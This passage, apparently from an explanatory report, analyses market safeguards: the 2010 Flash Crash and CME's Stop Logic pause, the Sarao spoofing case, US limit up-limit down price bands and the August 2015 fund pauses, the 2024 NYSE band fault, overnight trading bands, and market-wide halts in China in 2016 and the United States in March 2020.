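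| Last 15 seconds | about 18 points | 1.2 points a second |
| Last half-second | 12.75 points | 26 points a second |
| Last 5 milliseconds | 6 points | 1,200 points a second |

Durkin pointed out that blinking takes 300 to 400 milliseconds. The final cascade of stop orders lasted five milliseconds, so nobody could have seen it and reacted before it ended. If an operator with a kill switch had needed two seconds to notice the slide and stop the market, and prices had kept falling at the pace of the last half-second, the E-mini would have lost another 51 points, nearly as much as in the previous four and a half minutes.

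Without new buyers, sellers trading 400 contracts every five milliseconds would have used up the remaining buy orders in about 13 milliseconds. The next trade would then have taken place at whatever price a buyer offered, however low.

A person could have acted earlier. Everyone watching the market could see the fall, and four and a half minutes is about as long as the NYSE took to telephone Knight in 2012. But it would have been hard to decide whether to halt trading. Investors had been worried all day about Greece's debts, so a steep fall might have been a genuine response to the news. In that case, a long halt would have locked people who needed to reduce their risk out of the most heavily traded American share-index product. A five-second pause is much easier to justify because it does little harm if it proves unnecessary. The exchange could therefore automate the decision and accept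 some unnecessary pauses.

### The shares that went on falling

Stop Logic covered CME's own markets, and the stock exchanges had nothing like it. CME Group told Congress later that month that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause while the stock market kept falling steeply. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, after the E-mini had reopened. Three minutes later it traded at one cent, and a minute after that it was back at $39.51. At one point, a share in Apple sold for almost $100,000.

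Such prices were possible because of stub quotes, which are orders placed so far from the market price that nobody expects them to trade. A market maker could post a placeholder offer to buy at one cent. When no higher offers to buy remained, an investor's sell order traded against the placeholder.

The NYSE had its own brake, described in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012). When a share's price moved by a set amount, usually between 1% and 5%, the exchange switched that share from automatic trading to a manual auction for anything from a fraction of a second to a minute or two. According to Durkin, orders then went to other exchanges, which were also short of buyers and had no similar protection. Nanex, a company that sells market data, rejected the idea that this switch caused the crash, but it could still have made prices worse on the other exchanges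 after the fall began.

The market-wide circuit breakers, which could have halted all trading, never triggered. Their first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, and the Dow was down almost 9% at its lowest. The thresholds suited slower crashes, and Durkin recommended lowering them and shortening the halts.

The sell program did not stop either. It sold its remaining 40,000 contracts between the pause and 2:51, at about 7,300 a minute, compared with 2,600 a minute before the pause. Prices rose anyway because buyers came back, so the pause cannot have worked by removing the large seller.

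Another CME safeguard, Velocity Logic, deals with the problem of linked markets on a small scale. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* explains that it pauses a futures contract together with its options, and keeps the options paused for a few seconds after the futures resume. This does not help when another exchange runs the linked market. Durkin objected that the single-stock halts introduced after the crash would stop and restart the members of an index at different times, so nobody could tell what the index was worth.

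### When every firm pauses at once

Many of the missing buyers had left because automatic stops inside their own firms had halted their trading. FOW's account of the staff report describes trading systems that shut themselves down when prices moved too far. Such a rule is sensible because an extreme price may be a sign of bad data, and a program that keeps trading on bad data can lose a fortune before anyone checks it, as Knight's later did.

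These firms were also the market's buyers, so each pause protected the firm that ordered it but raised the harm rate for everyone still trading. Suppose ten firms will each buy 1,000 shares at around $40, and an investor wants to sell 2,000. Two firms can take the whole order, and the price barely moves. If nine of the ten have paused, the investor sells 1,000 shares at around $40 and the rest at whatever price the next buyer offers, which might be $30 or a cent. That price may then trigger the pause at the tenth firm.

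Pre-action limits may have had the same effect. Arbitrageurs normally keep futures and shares in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. During the fall, the futures kept falling first, so these traders would have bought E-minis and sold shares repeatedly without a chance to reverse the trades. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that many of them reached the position limits agreed with the firms that guarantee their trades and had to stop, even though they could have profited easily from the price gaps. This is conjecture, because the data don't show individual firms' limits. If it is right, caps on exposure, which protect individual firms and would have saved Knight most of its loss, helped to keep futures and share prices out of line in 2010 because many firms reached them together.

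### Which trades stood

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many came from ordinary investors' stop orders. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled these trades.

The 60% cutoff was simple but arbitrary. If an investor's stop order sold a $40 share at $15, the exchange cancelled the sale and the investor got the share back. If it sold at $17, which is 57.5% below $40, the sale stood and the investor lost $23 a share. FOW reports that many trades at badly depressed prices stood. The rule could also hurt people who had helped by buying as prices fell. If someone bought the share at $15 and sold it at $30 a few minutes later, only the purchase would be cancelled, and they would owe a share they did not have.

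CME cancelled no trades, because its price limits had prevented the most extreme ones. Durkin argued that exchanges should change the price of a bad trade instead of cancelling it. The buyer in the example would still own the share, at a fairer price, and would not be left with only one of two paired trades. A buyer who took a real risk at $15 may have to pay far more than they had agreed to, but repricing would leave fewer traders with positions they had not chosen.

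### Who or what caused the fall

The regulators' staff blamed the large sell program and a nervous market already short of buyers. CME Group replied on 1 October 2010 that the program's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume. In the worst three and a half minutes, the seller's trades made up less than 5% of the total, and it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

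These figures are compatible with the staff's explanation. A program that aims for 9% of the previous minute's volume will fall below 9% of the current volume whenever trading is growing quickly, and its share would be about 5% if volume nearly doubled each minute. Total volume is also a poor measure of the program's effect, because it includes the contracts that fast traders passed back and forth. The program accounted for about 44% of the net selling by longer-term traders between 2:32 and 2:45. CME also had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly. CME's point about the timing is stronger. The program's selling did not prevent a rally after 2:45, so it cannot fully explain the fall before then, and the state of the market must have mattered too.

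Nanex raised a different objection. By its analysis, the program only posted offers to sell and waited for buyers to accept them, which would not have pushed the price down directly. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the company's data and found that half of its orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best price available.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that, as prices moved, fast traders traded the same way during the crash as they had on the three days before. They still cleared away the last offers at a given price just before it changed. Slower market makers did change their behaviour. By Lorden's formula, no monitor that checked each trader for unusual activity could have picked out the fast traders. The danger arose because their ordinary habits coincided with an unusually large seller and very few buyers.

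In 2015 Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, became a new suspect. He had used a program to place large orders to sell E-minis that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them. This practice, known as spoofing, makes other traders think that many people want to sell. Fortune (2016) reports that his orders on the day of the crash were worth about $200 million, more than a fifth of all orders in the period. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Plea Agreement*). The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that in the same month he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders on several days, including 6 May, and that a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. In 2020 he was sentenced to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash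 crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades may have contributed to the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues doubt that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They measured how E-mini prices responded to changes in the waiting orders on 34 days. Sarao typically placed 2,400 contracts several steps away from the current price, and an addition of that size lowered the price over the next five seconds by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Prices fell about 500 basis points in the crash, some 37,000 times as much. These measurements cover only average effects, however, and Aldrich and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that his orders drove some trading programs out of the market. Sarao admitted contributing to the order imbalance, but that does not settle whether he caused the crash, because similar imbalances had appeared on several days in late April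 and early May without one.

Stop Logic responded to the thin supply of buy orders and the stop orders about to execute, whatever had caused them. Knight's staff, by contrast, looked for the cause first.

### Whether the pause caused the recovery

The E-mini reached its lowest price just before the pause and climbed soon after it. CME has credited the pause with the recovery. Individual shares had no such pause and kept falling, which gives the claim some support. The comparison is loose, though, because the E-mini was far easier to trade than most shares and might have attracted buyers sooner anyway. SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500, is a closer match, and it recovered soon after the E-mini without a pause of its own.

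On a normal day, orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange respond to a change in the E-mini's price within about 7 or 8 milliseconds. Aldrich and colleagues found no such response for about eight minutes after the pause, so SPY may not simply have been following the E-mini. From shortly after 2:46:30, the two prices differed by five index points or more for roughly three minutes. Either the data links were overloaded or traders chose not to act across the two markets. The E-mini's rise could still have encouraged buying in SPY more slowly, since it was visible to people and programs.

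Menkveld and Yueshen date the first failure of the normal price relationship to about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, so the pause did not start this breakdown. But Aldrich and colleagues conclude that the pause may not have been entirely beneficial, because the two markets stayed out of step for so long afterwards.

Aldrich and colleagues propose another explanation for the recovery, which they call preliminary. As the crash began, reports of some SPY trades started to reach the market late, and the delay grew. Traders who saw old prices mixed with new ones had good reason to stop buying. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required these reports to be labeled as late, and the recovery began almost at once. If the confusion had driven buyers away, the labels may have brought them back. The researchers allow that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

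The pause certainly ended the cascade of stop orders, because the exchange's computers did not execute them for five seconds. It probably also helped buyers return, since it gave them time to place orders when almost no buy orders were left. But this was a single event, and several things happened within the same minute, so nobody can say how much of the 40-point rally would have happened without the pause.

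### Crashes that last less than a second

Smaller events of the same type are common. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) counted 18,520 of them in American shares between 2006 and 2011, or more than ten per trading day. Each was a run of at least ten price changes in the same direction that moved a share's price by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues argued in the published version of this research, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), that markets behave differently at speeds where people can no longer intervene. They found a sudden change to a regime in which only machines interact and extreme events are frequent, below about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes. Their explanation is that programs have few possible strategies at such speeds, so many do the same thing at once.

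Golub and colleagues offer a rival explanation based on market rules. American exchanges must respect the best price on every other exchange, but not the orders queued behind it. A trader with a large holding can use an intermarket sweep order to sell enough on every exchange to fill the orders at the best price there, then sell the rest on a single exchange. Those remaining sales can use up that exchange's higher bids and go through at very low prices, even if buyers elsewhere would have paid more.

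They examined 5,140 of these events from four especially volatile months. Sweep orders started about 68% of them, and automatic routing between exchanges another 5%. The remaining 28% fitted neither pattern. In one event, on 7 October 2008, 58 trades, all but the first of them sweep orders, pushed shares in the bank Goldman Sachs down by $1.89 in less than 400 milliseconds. The price recovered immediately. If the price fell evenly over the 86,000 shares traded, the sellers received about $81,000 less than they would have at the starting price.

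The two explanations overlap more than their supporters suggest, because the type of order that starts a crash does not show why a program sent it or whether other programs were doing the same. The evidence for sweep orders is more direct, since the trading records identify them, while the theory of crowding programs depends on inferred behaviour.

More recent data support a simpler condition that both accounts need, a shortage of waiting orders. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 such events in 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The increase is partly due to one unusual day, 28 January 2021, when American Airlines shares alone had 444. The largest price jumps tended to come with little trading, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened before an event began. They argue that it therefore matters little whether the trader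 is a person or a machine. Either can cancel orders and leave a gap among those still waiting, and either can then send an order that moves the price across the gap.

The events that Golub and colleagues studied lasted 413 milliseconds on average. Even Stop Logic's five-second pause would usually begin after such an event had ended, unless Stop Logic blocked the trades themselves. A seller can avoid the worst prices by setting a pre-action limit, which states in the order the lowest price they will accept.

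## Halts in single stocks and the morning of 24 August 2015

In June 2010, a month after the crash, the stock exchanges introduced automatic halts in single shares, and in 2013 they began replacing these halts with a system of price bands. On 24 August 2015 this system paused trading 1,278 times. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, and many came while prices were already recovering.

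### From halts to price bands

The 2010 rule was in force when Knight's router failed. It halted trading in a stock on every exchange for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. The SEC expected the pause to attract new orders and help the market settle on a reasonable price. The exchange that listed the stock could extend the pause if buy and sell orders were still far out of balance. The SEC told investors that the other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes even if the listing exchange had not.

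This halt took effect only after the price had moved. If a $50 stock ran out of buyers and the next sale went through at one cent, the halt came after that sale, and the exchanges still had to decide whether to cancel the trade.

The replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), started on 8 April 2013 and blocks such a sale in advance. Two central data processors, which combine the prices from all the exchanges, calculate a reference price for each stock by averaging the prices of its trades over the last five minutes. They publish a band around this price, and exchanges must have procedures to prevent trades outside the band. The LULD Plan website lists the current widths, and *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) gives the wider ones that applied in the first 15 minutes of the trading day in 2015.

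| Type of security | Band in 2026 | Band at the open in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (S&P 500 and Russell 1000 shares, heavily traded funds), above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| Tier 2 (most other securities), above $3 | 10% | 20% |
| Either tier, $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 40% |

Suppose a Tier 1 stock has a reference price of $50, so its price band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. Someone sends a large order to sell at any price. The order can trade with buyers at $49, $48 and $47.50, but not with one at $46. If the exchange displays the unsold shares at $47.50, the lowest price allowed, the stock enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds.

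If buyers take all of these shares within 15 seconds, or the seller cancels the rest, trading continues and the processor updates the band. With a five-minute average of $49, for example, the new band would run from $46.55 to $51.45. If any shares on offer remain unsold after 15 seconds, the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause for all exchanges. It then reopens the stock with an auction, which the band does not restrict. If the auction price is $46, this becomes the new reference price, with a band from $43.70 to $48.30.

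The band is therefore a pre-action limit, backed by a pause that acts as an automatic stop. The band protects the seller from a price of one cent, and the pause gives the market a way to reach a lower price if the stock really is worth less than $47.50.

A slow decline never reaches the band, because the reference price falls with the market. The reference price is the average over the last five minutes, which in a steady fall is roughly the price two and a half minutes ago. A steady fall therefore reaches a 5% band if it is faster than about 2% a minute, the same pace that triggered the 2010 halt. Slightly slower falls can also reach it, because the processors update the reference price only after it has moved by at least 1%.

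### Fifteen minutes of selling

SEC staff reconstructed the morning of 24 August 2015 in a research note, which is summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The E-mini had fallen 5%, its limit for trading before the stock market opened, and was paused from 9:25 until the market opened at 9:30. SPY, the S&P 500 fund, opened 5.2% below Friday's close. It was down 7.8% by 9:35, but by 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

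Many individual stocks fell much further. Between 9:30 and 9:45, shares in more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10% below Friday's close. JPMorgan, Ford and General Electric all briefly fell more than 20%, according to a paper by the asset manager BlackRock that Hedge Fund Alpha reprinted.

The staff note describes a surge of selling into a market with few buyers. Just after the open, trading volume in the largest companies was more than 400% higher than on comparison days. The number of shares that traders were offering to buy or sell near the market price was more than 70% lower for these companies, and more than 90% lower for exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds.

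Of the 1,278 pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, and 220 were in other securities, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Some of the funds were large and normally easy to trade. *Mini Flash Crash Bites Some ETFs* reports falls of 36% in a fund of dividend-paying shares, 42% in one that holds the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts, and about 50% in a "Conservative Allocation" fund.

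### Funds without a reliable value

Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. To buy an underpriced fund safely, they need to know what those shares are worth and be able to sell them at once.

On 24 August, traders often could neither value a fund's stocks reliably nor count on being able to trade them. The NYSE opens its stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Other exchanges were trading the rest, but without the opening auction that usually sets a dependable price. Suppose a fund holds ten stocks that were worth $10 each on Friday. Seven have opened 5% lower, and the other three could be down by anywhere from 0% to 20%. The fund is then worth between $90.50 and $96.50, and a cautious trader will pay no more than $90.50, or less if a pause might stop them from selling the shares afterwards.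 Reggie Browne, a fund trader at Cantor Fitzgerald, said in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* that funds were "acting independent of" the fair value of their holdings.

Under another automatic rule, when a share falls 10% in a day, short sellers may generally sell it only above the highest price any buyer is offering, so they have to wait for a buyer to come up to their price. This restriction took effect in more than 2,000 securities that day, including S&P 500 companies that made up over 37% of the index by value. It was meant to slow the selling of falling shares, but it must also have hindered traders who wanted to sell shares short and buy underpriced funds.

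The late openings also affected the market-wide circuit breaker, which would have halted all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index had fallen 7%. The official index used Friday's prices for NYSE stocks that had not yet opened, so it showed a fall of only 5.2%. SPY, whose price reflected actual trades, was down 8% at its lowest point.

Missing prices can't fully explain the collapse of the funds. All the stocks listed on Nasdaq opened on time, yet QQQ, a fund that holds the 100 largest non-financial ones, also fell steeply. In InvestmentNews' *High-frequency traders offer three solutions to solve ETF trouble when volatility spikes*, Marko Kolanovic of JPMorgan estimated that the iShares Core S&P 500 fund was about 20% below its fair value at 9:36. SPY, another fund, holds the same stocks and had the same missing prices, but it fell about as much as the value of those stocks.

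Gerig and Murphy, economists at the SEC, compared funds that paused with funds that did not. They divided 926 funds into quarters by various measures. Funds in the quarter with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those in the quarter with the smallest. Funds in the quarter with the largest drops in waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those in the quarter with the smallest. The funds that usually moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved least closely with it, perhaps because investors sell such funds when they want to get out of the market quickly.

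A model with four such measures perfectly separated 20 very similar funds of American shares into those that paused and those that did not. This is limited evidence, because four measures can easily fit 20 cases. Still, because such similar funds fared so differently that morning, the selling and the shortage of buyers in each fund probably mattered at least as much as the missing share prices.

### Pauses that held back the recovery

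The bands apply to rises as well as falls, so they can also pause trading in a fund that is recovering quickly after falling too far. *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that 60% of the pauses came while prices were climbing back from their lows.

The rules for reopening made this worse. NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed many of the funds, limited how far the reopening auction price could be from the last price before the pause. Financial Advisor reported that SEC staff found these narrow limits slowed the rebound and may have caused more pauses.

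Suppose a fund worth $45 has dropped to $30 and trading in it has paused. If the auction can raise the price by at most 2%, the fund reopens at $30.60. Buyers immediately push it to the top of its 5% band, $32.13, but nobody wants to sell a fund worth $45 at that price, so after 15 seconds trading pauses again. Each round raises the price by about 7%, so getting back to $45 takes six rounds, or about half an hour.

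Real funds followed much the same pattern. The PowerShares S&P 500 Low Volatility fund paused 35 seconds after the opening bell. It reopened at 9:36, 9:42 and 9:48, and each time it paused again after 15 seconds, the shortest time the rules allow. It traded for less than two minutes in the first half-hour.

Market makers often didn't place orders in the reopening auctions, which prolonged the cycle, according to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*. They had good reason to be careful, because a trader who bought in the auction might be unable to sell 15 seconds later.

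The ICI, which represents fund companies, argued that the bands had succeeded in halting trading and that the exchanges' uncoordinated reopening rules caused the trouble. This is a fair assessment of the bands as a defence against one-cent trades. But the bands also paused funds because their prices were returning to normal, which is close to a false stop, even if the reopening rules made these pauses more frequent.

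Investors who sold during those minutes lost money by doing so. Market orders were four times their usual number, according to the BlackRock paper. InvestmentNews reports that orders meant to sell after a 15% fall went through at a loss of 30%. An investor in a fund that closed at $50 on Friday would have expected about $42.50 a share from such an order and received $35. If the fund ended the day down 4.2%, as SPY did, it closed at $47.90, so the sale cost the investor $12.90 a share, which the buyer gained.

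Stop orders clearly added to the selling, but an order to sell once a price has fallen 15% cannot start the fall, and it does little damage when enough buyers are waiting. Some commentators blamed stop orders for the crash, and CFA Institute's *Did Investor Stop Orders or Liquidity Disincentives Cause Aug ’15 Flash Crash?* (2016) takes up that debate.

### Wider reopenings and fewer gaps

The NYSE reviewed the morning with the consulting firm McKinsey. It moved to widen the limits on auction prices, extend a pause automatically when orders do not balance, and end stop orders on the exchange. An extension keeps a security closed for longer, but one ten-minute pause that ends at a sensible price does less harm than five short pauses that do not end at one.

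The exchanges also fixed flaws in the price bands. The fund company Global X explains that, before the changes, if a security opened without a trade, its first reference price was the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell. On a morning with few orders, this could be far from the security's true value. If the highest bid for a $45 fund was $20 and the lowest offer to sell was $50, the midpoint was $35, and a 10% band around it excluded the fund's true value. The processors now use the previous closing price in such cases. The exchanges also dropped the double-width bands at the open, though the bands for Tier 1 securities still double in width in the last 25 minutes of the day.

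Securities could also trade briefly after a pause before the new bands arrived. The LULD Plan's current *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* prohibits exchanges from resuming trading without them. If a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening a stock, other exchanges can get new bands and resume trading after ten minutes at the earliest. These bands are three times the normal width for the first 30 seconds.

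Recent figures suggest that the bands usually work without a pause. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states in 2025, of which about 11% turned into pauses. In the rest, buyers or sellers cleared the waiting orders within 15 seconds. The 10,763 pauses in 2025 averaged 43 a day, compared with 1,278 on 24 August 2015. About 65% of the 2025 pauses were in shares of smaller companies. The roughly 1,300 heavily traded exchange-traded products in Tier 1 had fewer than one pause a day combined.

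The committee concluded that the bands needed no adjustment, but its members are the exchanges and FINRA, which run the system. Its counts don't show how many pauses prevented a bad price. An average year is also a weak test of the rule, because the rule's worst failure came on one extraordinary morning.

The right width of price bands for funds is still disputed. In October 2023 the exchanges proposed an LULD Plan amendment that would have moved nearly all exchange-traded products into Tier 1, halving the bands of many smaller funds. Narrower bands block more bad prices but can also cause more unnecessary pauses. The SEC rejected the proposal in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

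### When the bands were wrong

On 3 June 2024 the system for pausing single stocks failed. The Consolidated Tape Association, which runs the data processor for NYSE-listed shares, had installed new software, and there was a problem with the price bands from 9:30 to 10:27, according to a notice quoted by The Stack (2024). *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%* (Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke, 2024) reported that exchanges wrongly paused about 40 stocks.

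At about 9:50, around a dozen trades in Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway also went through at $185.10 a share, 99.97% below the previous trading day's close of $627,400. A correct band of 5% or even 10% would have blocked all of these trades. The same fault therefore caused false stops in some stocks and let others trade at absurd prices.

The first visible sign of trouble was a set of wrongful pauses shortly before 9:45. The CTA fixed the problem about 45 minutes later by switching to a backup data centre that was still running the previous software. This worked because the previous software was sound, whereas at Knight, going back to the old version had spread the fault to seven more servers.

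Berkshire stayed halted for more than an hour after the fix. Trading resumed at 11:35 with a first trade at $648,000, according to *Berkshire Hathaway resumes trade after NYSE glitch showed shares down 99.97%*. Before then, customers of the broker Interactive Brokers had placed buy orders, hoping to pay close to the $185 they had seen. When the stock reopened, the price jumped as high as $741,941 and the orders went through, according to Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Faces $48M Loss Following NYSE Trading Error*.

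The NYSE cancelled the trades at $185.10, but it and the other exchanges let the expensive purchases stand. Interactive Brokers took over many of these from its customers and lost about $48 million, and the NYSE rejected all its claims for compensation. The customers share some of the blame, since an order with a maximum price of $650,000 could not have traded at $740,000. But the loss arose entirely after the halt began, and the harm from the long halt and the reopening was permanent, whereas the exchanges could cancel the mistaken trades made earlier.

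### Trading through the night

On 6 December 2026 Nasdaq and NYSE Arca began trading for 23 hours a day, five days a week, according to Hindustan Times' *US stock exchanges begin 23/5 trading, extending stock market access* (2026). The first session ran from 9 p.m. on Sunday to 8 p.m. on Monday, followed by a one-hour maintenance break (Associated Press, *Wall Street was up all night*, 2026). Fewer people trade at night, so a single order can move prices further.

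The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets separate, fixed price bands for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The exchanges calculate them from the day's closing price and the last price before 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher. If a stock closes at $50 and its last price before 7:45 p.m. is $48, its overnight band runs from $38.40 to $60.

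Exchanges must prevent trades outside an overnight band, but a stock does not pause automatically when its price reaches the band. The listing exchange can still decide to halt a stock, for instance when orders keep arriving outside the band, but the stock then stays closed for the rest of the overnight session. This rules out repeated pauses like those of August 2015, but the band is so wide that a buyer could pay nearly 20% too much without triggering any safeguard. The exchanges describe the bands as a first phase and plan to revise them once they have data on overnight trading.

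The overnight bands end at 4 a.m. because companies often publish their results before the market opens, and the exchanges want prices to be able to respond. The daytime bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The plan sets no bands for the other nine and a half hours of the 23-hour day.

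## Market-wide halts: China in January 2016 and the United States in March 2020

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within the week, after it closed the market early on two of the first four trading days. The United States has had a market-wide circuit breaker since 1988. It halted trading four times in March 2020, and the exchanges kept its thresholds unchanged.

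A fall large enough to halt a whole market usually has no single faulty program behind it, so a halt cannot remove the cause. A halt can give buyers time to return and traders time to absorb the news. But traders know the thresholds in advance, and some may sell early because they expect a halt.

### The rule that followed the 1987 crash

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%. A presidential commission argued that exchanges should plan their halts instead of waiting for "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The exchanges adopted the first market-wide circuit breakers the next year, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and FINRA wrote with advisers from six financial firms.

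The 1988 rule stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. These were falls of 12% and 19% at the time, but as the Dow rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage. By 27 October 1997 the exchanges had raised the first threshold to 350 points, but that was a fall of only 4.54%. The Dow reached it at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for 30 minutes. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the Dow had fallen another 200 points to the second threshold. Because less than an hour of trading remained, the market closed for the day, down 7.2%.

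SEC staff pointed out that the Dow had fallen by as much as 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they found little evidence that buyers had run out. The consensus afterwards was that the thresholds were too low. They were also close together, and the second could end the day's trading, which may have added to the selling after the first halt. In 1998 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. The fall in the Flash Crash stopped just short of 10%, and in 2012 the exchanges lowered the thresholds.

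The present rule compares the S&P 500 with its previous close. A fall of 7% halts trading for 15 minutes, as does a fall of 13%. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

### China: two percentage points from a closed market

The CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, lost 45% in three months in the summer of 2015. China's securities regulator responded with a circuit breaker that took effect on 1 January 2016. If the index moved 5% from its previous close in either direction, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, the market closed until the next day.

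Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, give the times of the halts.

| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, first halt | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | about 1:27 p.m. | about 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |
| Trading time lost to the early close | about 1.5 hours | about 3.5 hours |

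On 4 January, the second halt began 21 minutes after the start of the first, and the market was open for only about six of those minutes. On 7 January, it was open for about one minute between the halts, or three according to Liu (2023). The 29 minutes in the title of Cendrowski (2016), *China’s Trading Day Only Lasted 29 Minutes*, cover the whole session, including the first halt, which took up more than half of that time.

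The regulator suspended the rule that evening. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, the regulator said the circuit breaker had not worked as expected and had amplified volatility.

China's thresholds were almost the same as the 4.54% and 7.2% at which American trading had stopped in 1997. Once trading resumed after a 5% fall, a further fall of 2.1% would close the market. A rough calculation shows how likely this was even if nobody rushed to sell. Suppose that prices move up and down at random, with no trend. The chance that they touch a lower level before the end of the day is then about

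P = 2 × Φ(−d / (σ√n))

where d is the distance to that level (measured in logarithms), σ is the typical price change in one minute, n is the number of minutes left, and Φ gives the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a given value. Jian and colleagues measured a σ of 0.18% for CSI 300 futures while the rule was in force. The table compares the actual second threshold with one six points below the first, which is the American spacing.

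| Second threshold | Further fall needed | Chance of reaching it, 4 January | Chance of reaching it, 7 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.1% | 22% | 42% |
| 11% | 6.3% | 0.02% | 1.4% |

Anyone who needed to sell on 7 January therefore had good reason to fear they would not get another chance that day. If the thresholds had been six points apart, they could have waited.

Random movement cannot explain how quickly the second halt came, however, because the same formula gives odds of about 1 in 100,000 for a further 2.1% fall within seven minutes. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors scrambling to sell on 4 January before a 7% fall could lock them in, and the day's trading volume peaked after the market reopened. Some of those orders would have come without the rule, because bad news and worried sellers can accumulate during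 any 15-minute halt. Part of the fall after the reopening may therefore have been a delayed continuation of the earlier one.

### The four American halts of March 2020

As the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days in March 2020.

| Date | Halt begins | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
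| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index kept falling after every halt, but its decline never reached 13%. If the United States had used China's spacing, with a second threshold at 9% that closed the market, the same price movements would have ended trading early on 12, 16 and 18 March. On 18 March, investors would have missed a recovery of more than four percentage points.

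The halts took effect quickly on the stock exchanges. A central data processor receives a new index value every second and automatically sends a message when the index crosses a threshold. On 16 March it did so one second after the open, before most of the shares in the index had completed their opening auctions. S&P had changed its calculation after August 2015 to use prices from all exchanges, so the index no longer depended on each share's home exchange.

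Futures trading took longer to stop because CME did not receive the automatic messages. Its staff halted trading by hand after hearing of each halt on a conference call that the NYSE had opened in advance. This took about a minute, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. CME cancelled none of those trades, while the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that they had reported after the halts began.

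At the SEC's request, the MWCB Working Group studied whether the halts had helped. It compared the four days with halts to January 2020, when markets were calm, and to the other turbulent trading days between 24 February and 1 May. Prices were unusually volatile before the halts, but volatility soon fell to about the level of the other turbulent days. About as many shares traded in the opening and reopening auctions combined as in January's opening auctions, so the halts did not seem to drive buyers and sellers away. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

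The study also supports one of the changes made after August 2015, which was to extend the reopening auction when the price reached its limit. Funds whose exchanges did this were less likely to pause again soon after reopening.

The case for a calming effect is weaker, because no comparison day shows what would have happened on 9 March without a halt. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the open, when prices are often at their most volatile, so prices might have settled anyway. Most of the group's members also run or use the system they were judging.

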